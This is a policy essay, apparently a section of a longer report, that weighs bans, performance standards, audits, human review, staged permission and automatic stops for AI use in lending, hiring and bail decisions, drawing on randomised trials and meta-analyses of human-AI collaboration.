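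Reed and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data may adopt similar strategies even if the firms using them never coordinate. They overstate the contrast with people when they say that correlated human behaviour is always intentional, since loan officers with the same prejudice can refuse the same applicants without any agreement. They are more convincing on supervision. They quote the 2026 Mills Review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that changes to shared models can affect many firms at once in ways no single firm can see. A regulator could look for this by running the same sample of applications through every large lender's system and counting the applicants that every system refuses.

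### Certifying one task at a time

A regulator can avoid many of these problems by certifying a particular use instead of a model. The bank would fix the version, settings, instructions, tools and document format, then test that combination on a random sample of its own past applicants. The test would need as many cases as a test of an ordinary credit score, and would likewise lack repayment data for applicants the bank refused. The certificate would not cover a loan officer who pastes a file into another chatbot, but the law could forbid uncertified uses.

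The certificate should expire when the model changes, which can happen soon. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their exam questions, but Google retired it and redirected requests to a newer version before they could test it on the finished exam. A bank may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and its provider could replace the model several times in that period.

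The bank can speed this up by running each new version on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. If it keeps reusing the same cases, however, developers may tune the model to them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, partly to keep them out of training data, and a regulator could keep a private set of loan files for the same reason. The bank could also download an open model and leave it unchanged, which would give it a stable system to certify, but it would miss later improvements.

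Checking a random sample of live decisions is the closest equivalent to testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. The auditor picks cases after the system has decided them, so the system cannot behave better on the sampled cases. This works well for errors an auditor can find in the file, such as a misread income or an invented reason for refusal. Even Stanovsky and colleagues, who reject approval based on pre-release tests, want audits of real outputs, along with mandatory human oversight of high-risk systems. Such audits probably have to be compulsory because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance.

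A regulator could also require the system to abstain from doubtful cases and pass them to a person. The rule would have to limit how often the system abstains, or it could meet any error limit by deciding almost nothing. In a ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

Abstention also depends on detecting doubt, and models often give no sign of it. When models in *Humanity's First Exam* got a question wrong, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A bank could instead run each application through the model several times and send it to an officer if the answers differ. That would catch many of the model's intermittent mistakes but none that it makes every time.

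### As good as a human

Many tasks, such as advising a customer or handling a complaint, have no agreed way to count errors, and the law often requires only "reasonable care". Judges apply that standard to people by asking what another competent person would have done. Reed and colleagues doubt that judges can imagine themselves in an AI system's position in the same way.

Where a good measure of performance exists, as for reading medical scans, Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators use it to set a minimum, probably starting at human performance and rising over time. Where no good measure exists, they propose human parity, which other professionals could assess, as doctors already assess doctors. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That benchmark is stricter than the average driver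 and helps to specify which humans the system must match. Reed and colleagues would allow exceptions where qualified people are scarce. A diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist might be acceptable if patients would otherwise wait a long time to see one.

A human-parity standard gives courts a familiar question and avoids a number that nobody can justify, but it is harder to apply when people and machines make different mistakes. On the questions in the final version of *Humanity's First Exam* that people also tried, they were right 91% of the time. The best model was right 98% of the time across the whole exam. The researchers had selected questions that people could answer and models had failed, so the comparison was, if anything, unfair to the models. Among the candidate questions, people were worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while counting objects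 and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas.

A professional who reviewed one of the model's mistakes might conclude that the system falls below the human standard, because no competent person would have made that mistake, while one who counted mistakes over 1,000 cases might conclude that the system is well above it. Reed and colleagues do not specify which comparison should decide. Counting is better for a regulator that wants fewer people harmed, provided that the model's unusual mistakes are not much more serious than human ones. Reviewing individual cases is closer to how courts judge negligence, but could lead a bank to abandon a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

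Reed and colleagues also argue that firms already accept the risk that an employee will go rogue and will have to accept the same risk from AI. But a bad loan officer handles only some of one bank's applications, and the bank can replace that officer. A model with the same error rate may handle every application at several banks. A standard based on human performance would therefore have to compare a shared model with all the officers it replaces, including how often applicants wrongly refused by one officer could get a loan from another.

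## Can the two approaches be combined?

A law can combine parts of a ban with parts of a performance standard. For example, it can forbid AI from making a decision alone but let it advise the person who decides. It can also lift a ban once a system has done well in a trial, or allow a use until errors exceed a set limit. Several rules like these are already in force.

### AI advises and a person decides

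The most common combination bars AI from making the final decision but lets it influence every step before it. Article 22 of the GDPR works roughly this way. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

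Green concludes from earlier research that people cannot reliably do what these texts require, since they accept bad advice and reject good advice. London police officers who checked alerts from a live face recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Green mentions a counterexample, in which staff at a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors. But Green thinks requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed tool look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes to the official who approved them.

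### Do judges decide better with a score?

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for people at their first bail hearing. The score uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Staff gave the judge a printout with the score and a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, but only if the case number was even.

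The score barely changed how many people had to pay. Among 1,891 first arrests, the judge accepted a signature from 705 of 943 people without the score and 705 of 948 with it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same data to check whether the score made the judge more accurate. They counted it as an error to demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without paying, or to accept a signature from someone who would not. Selective labels hide many of these errors, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 similar people each include the same unknown number who would behave well. If the judge accepts a signature from 600 of these well-behaved people without the score and 620 with it, 20 fewer people face needless bail when the judge sees the score, although nobody knows how many others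 still face it. A regulator could therefore learn whether adding AI raises or lowers a court's error rate without learning the rate itself.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Always following the recommendation would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, largely because it would have required cash from more people who did not need to pay. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since. These results come from interim data in one county.

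A second trial, in four Utah counties, found a larger effect on decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from documents, without a hearing. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges demanded bail in 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and in 72% if they had. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harms, and the case for showing judges the score is stronger the more harm a lawmaker attributes to cash bail itself.

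The same paper supports Wang and colleagues' point that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A high score does not show that bail would prevent a rearrest, so a limit on the score's errors would not stop judges from demanding bail where it does no good.

Judges may also ignore a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for non-violent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just above or below the cut-off. Those on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to prison or jail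 got one. Overall incarceration for these crimes did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Much of the gap between the tool's advice and judges' decisions came from judges' leniency towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool rated them as riskier, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. A regulator who counted every departure from the score as human error would therefore misclassify some deliberate leniency.

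Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for these crimes fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

### When does a person improve on AI?

Experiments on other tasks show when human involvement helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that very different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating content, that loss was 0.27.

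The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, involving a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with leaving the task to the AI. Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
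| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this correlation does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

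An advice-only rule is therefore usually more accurate than a ban that leaves people to decide alone. It is less accurate than letting AI decide wherever AI is the better decider, which will be true of more tasks as AI improves. Huq's warning that human review can add errors also matters more as systems improve. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if:

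c × e > w × (1 − e), or c/w > (1 − e)/e

If the system errs 10% of the time, human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

### Reviewing what a language model writes

A loan officer who reviews a language model's work reads a fluent argument instead of a number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that this fluency makes people defer more, but found no study that tested this directly. Its clearest evidence on deference comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists made-up suggestions and said they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong,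 accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real tools may mislead people less often, because the researchers' made-up suggestions had an unusually high error rate.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people given recommendations by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose equally from each racial group.

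Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

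Not every study finds that people copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. The doctors seem to have kept their own judgement, though they may simply have ignored the chatbot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. A law that relies on human reviewers could therefore require tests of them as well as of the AI, for example by adding files with known errors to a loan officer's queue and counting how many the officer catches.

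### A ban that lifts when a system proves itself

Green would have institutions decide whether to use an algorithm, rather than rely on individual reviewers to oversee it. A government agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify this in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves those decisions and that any human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This is a ban by default, like the presumption of illegitimacy that Wang and colleagues propose, but an agency still needs a way to gather evidence about a tool it is not yet allowed to use.

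Utah is testing one way to combine the two approaches in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

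This many cases is enough to reveal a bad system but not a rare fault. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to 0.6%. A system that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. A law that copied this design should also cap the number of errors allowed at each stage, since a system could otherwise advance just by handling enough cases. The physician also needs to stay alert, and the radiologists' experience suggests this is hard after a run of correct answers.

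Staged permission suits acne treatment because a physician can judge a prescription the same day, and a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. In loans, hiring and bail, the harm takes longer to appear, so the stages would have to depend on outcomes instead of the number of cases. The table shows one possible version.

| Stage | Loans | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | Until the first borrowers have had a year to repay | Until the first recruits have worked for six months | Always, if the decision is to detain |
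| A person reviews decisions afterwards | Refusals within days, so that the bank can reverse them | Rejections before the employer fills the job | Releases, within a day |
| A person checks a sample | The bank lends to a few applicants the AI refused | The employer interviews a few applicants the AI rejected | The court compares similar cases decided with and without AI |

A bank with 1,000 applications a month would reach its 500th applicant in about two weeks, before most new borrowers' first payments were due. Even a year is a short time to judge the decisions, since many loans go bad later. The bank could use early warnings, such as missed payments in the first six months, and an officer could immediately check the files for errors such as a misread income.

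Most employers would never reach the later stages alone. A firm that hires 50 people a year needs ten years to see how 500 recruits turn out. Software vendors could pool results from many employers, but they should pool only similar jobs, because a tool that works well for one job might work badly for another.

Bail decisions take the longest to test. The Dane County trial assigned cases for 30 months and planned to follow each one for two years, so the last outcomes would arrive about four and a half years after the start. A provider might replace a language model several times in that period. Wrongful detention also does immediate harm, and no later correction can give the person back the lost time. The AI could therefore start with the power to release people but not to detain them, much as *AllotNet* may not reject a claim for aid by itself. The Utah figures suggest this power would matter,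 because judges there often demanded bail when the tool advised against it. A wrongful release can also do permanent harm if the person commits a violent crime, so the first stage should probably cover only minor charges.

### Rules about management

Coglianese and Crum would rather regulate how firms manage AI than impose either a ban or a fixed test. A fixed rule requires the regulator to know in advance which uses and designs are safe, and developers usually know more about that than regulators do. A ban also stops useful applications that nobody has thought of yet. Uniform tests are hard to set in advance because AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and often change after release. Coglianese and Crum do accept tests for narrow tasks. For example, the same test can apply to a car's brakes whether or not they use AI.

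In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese objected that general standards for AI tend to use words like "fair" and "safe" without specifying how fair or how safe AI must be.

A management-based rule makes firms plan, test and monitor. It could also require outside audits, incident reports and attempts to break the system before release. Firms would have stricter duties for riskier tools, up to getting the regulator's approval for their plans. Coglianese and Crum report some success with this approach elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to plan for safety.

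One of Coglianese and Crum's examples supports their argument less well than they suggest. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. They say an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. But the company had put a human driver in the car to take over if the system failed, and the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. A plan that depends on human vigilance can fail even when the company has followed it.

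Firms may also comply only on paper. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms can produce the required plans in "the most pro forma manner", and Coglianese warns in The Regulatory Review that audits and assessments can become "rote paperwork exercises" over time. Police in Florence, Kentucky, apparently had a sound written policy on face recognition when they arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on the basis of a match. Paper compliance is harder to spot in a bank than in a food factory, because a food factory's customers fall ill, while a borrower who was wrongly refused looks like any other refused borrower.

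A regulator can check the errors a firm reports by drawing its own sample of decisions and comparing the results. Stanovsky and colleagues' proposal to combine human oversight with audits of real outputs would serve a similar purpose. Such checks add measurement to the management duties without requiring the same error limit for every use.

Coglianese and Crum also allow a few fixed rules alongside the management duties, such as requiring chatbots to refer anyone who asks how to harm themselves to a crisis line. Bans are still necessary where the objection is not about risk. An employer could manage emotion recognition carefully and keep excellent records, but its workers still could not easily refuse it.

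### Scheduled reviews

A ban based on AI's poor accuracy can remain in force after the accuracy improves, so a law can require a review of the ban. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses itself, within limits, but only new legislation can change the bans.

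If the Commission finds no reason to act, or if legislators ignore its advice, the bans stay. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, a ban lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Such a clause suits a ban whose only justification is that the technology is unreliable. It suits a ban on live police surveillance much less, because more reliable cameras make the surveillance more effective.

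Reviews also need evidence, and a ban stops the use that would produce it. Developers can still test a system in a laboratory, but that will not show how managers would use it on workers. A law with a review date should therefore authorise a small trial, unless the trial would do the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Without new evidence, a review's outcome may depend mostly on politics. New Orleans relaxed its ban on face recognition amid worry about violent crime.

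### Automatic stops

A performance standard can include a similar safeguard by requiring use of the AI to stop as soon as its errors pass a limit. Stock exchanges have such a rule for falling prices. Trading in American shares normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops 7% in a day, and nobody has to prove the cause first.

For AI, an auditor would regularly check a random sample of decisions. Suppose the law allows an error rate of 2% and the auditor checks 200 decisions a month. A system exactly at the limit would average four errors per sample, but some samples would contain more by chance. The law might therefore stop the system only if the auditor finds nine or more errors in a sample.

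| True error rate | Chance of a stop in any one month | Chance of at least one stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 2% (the limit) | 2% | 22% |
| 4% | 41% | Over 99% |
| 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The rule detects a sudden failure almost immediately but may take two or three months to detect a doubling of the error rate. Over a year, it would also stop about one in five systems whose error rate is exactly at the limit. A larger sample would reduce both problems but cost more.

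If a system must stop automatically when its error rate exceeds a legal limit, officials are not tempted to wait. Such a rule could have kept British police chiefs from abandoning their stricter face recognition setting when forces complained of lost leads. But it works only for errors that an auditor can see within weeks, such as a false match or a misread payslip. Wrongful loan refusals would trigger the stop only if the bank was also lending to a sample of the people its system refused.

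Someone also has to make the decisions after a stop. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers may have to choose between refusing everyone and asking the regulator for an exemption. If ten banks share a model, a stop could halt lending at all of them at once. The law should therefore require each bank to keep a working alternative, although this requirement reduces the savings from automation.

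### A loan, a job application and a bail decision

Four questions, asked in order, help to choose between these rules:

1. *Is the objection about error?* If it would still apply to a system that never erred, the law should ban the use. Otherwise the next question matters.
2. *Can anyone observe the errors in time to act?* If not, an error limit is unenforceable, and AI should only advise until a trial shows how often it errs.
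3. *Can the harm be undone?* If so, the law can permit the use with an error limit and an automatic stop. If not, a person should approve every decision that could do lasting harm.
4. *Can an inspector detect the use?* If not, the duty should fall on the person who decides, with logs and penalties to back it up.

The objection to using AI for loan decisions is mainly about error. A bank can observe defaults, though slowly, and can estimate wrongful refusals if it lends to a few of the people it would normally turn down. A refused applicant can usually apply elsewhere, unless every lender uses the same model. Bank examiners already inspect lenders' records. Staged permission therefore suits lending better than a ban. It should include a separate limit on wrongful refusals and an automatic stop for errors visible in the file. In line with the table of stages, loan officers should approve each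 decision until the first borrowers have had a year to repay.

In hiring, a ban makes sense for AI that infers applicants' emotions, because the objection to it would remain even if the AI were perfectly accurate. The objection to ranking CVs is mostly about error and discrimination, but few employers can measure how well they choose, and they don't learn how the people they reject would have performed. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere but has lost the chance at that job. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot. Management-based rules are more realistic for ranking, and would require employers to keep records and interview a random sample of rejected applicants. Regulators could set an error limit for large vendors on common jobs, such as call centre work, where the vendors have enough results to measure.

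Part of the objection to using AI in bail decisions is that nobody should go to jail for a crime they have not committed, which applies equally to a judge's predictions. If lawmakers accept preventive detention anyway, the remaining objection is that AI can make mistakes. Courts can observe what released defendants do, but only after months or years. A randomised trial can show whether AI makes decisions better or worse, but it cannot give people back the weeks they spent in jail. AI could therefore recommend release, and perhaps order it for minor charges after such a trial, while a judge decides every detention. Courts can detect most use of AI in detention decisions if judges have to work through accounts that keep logs, because few people make these decisions and defence lawyers have good reason to ask for the records.
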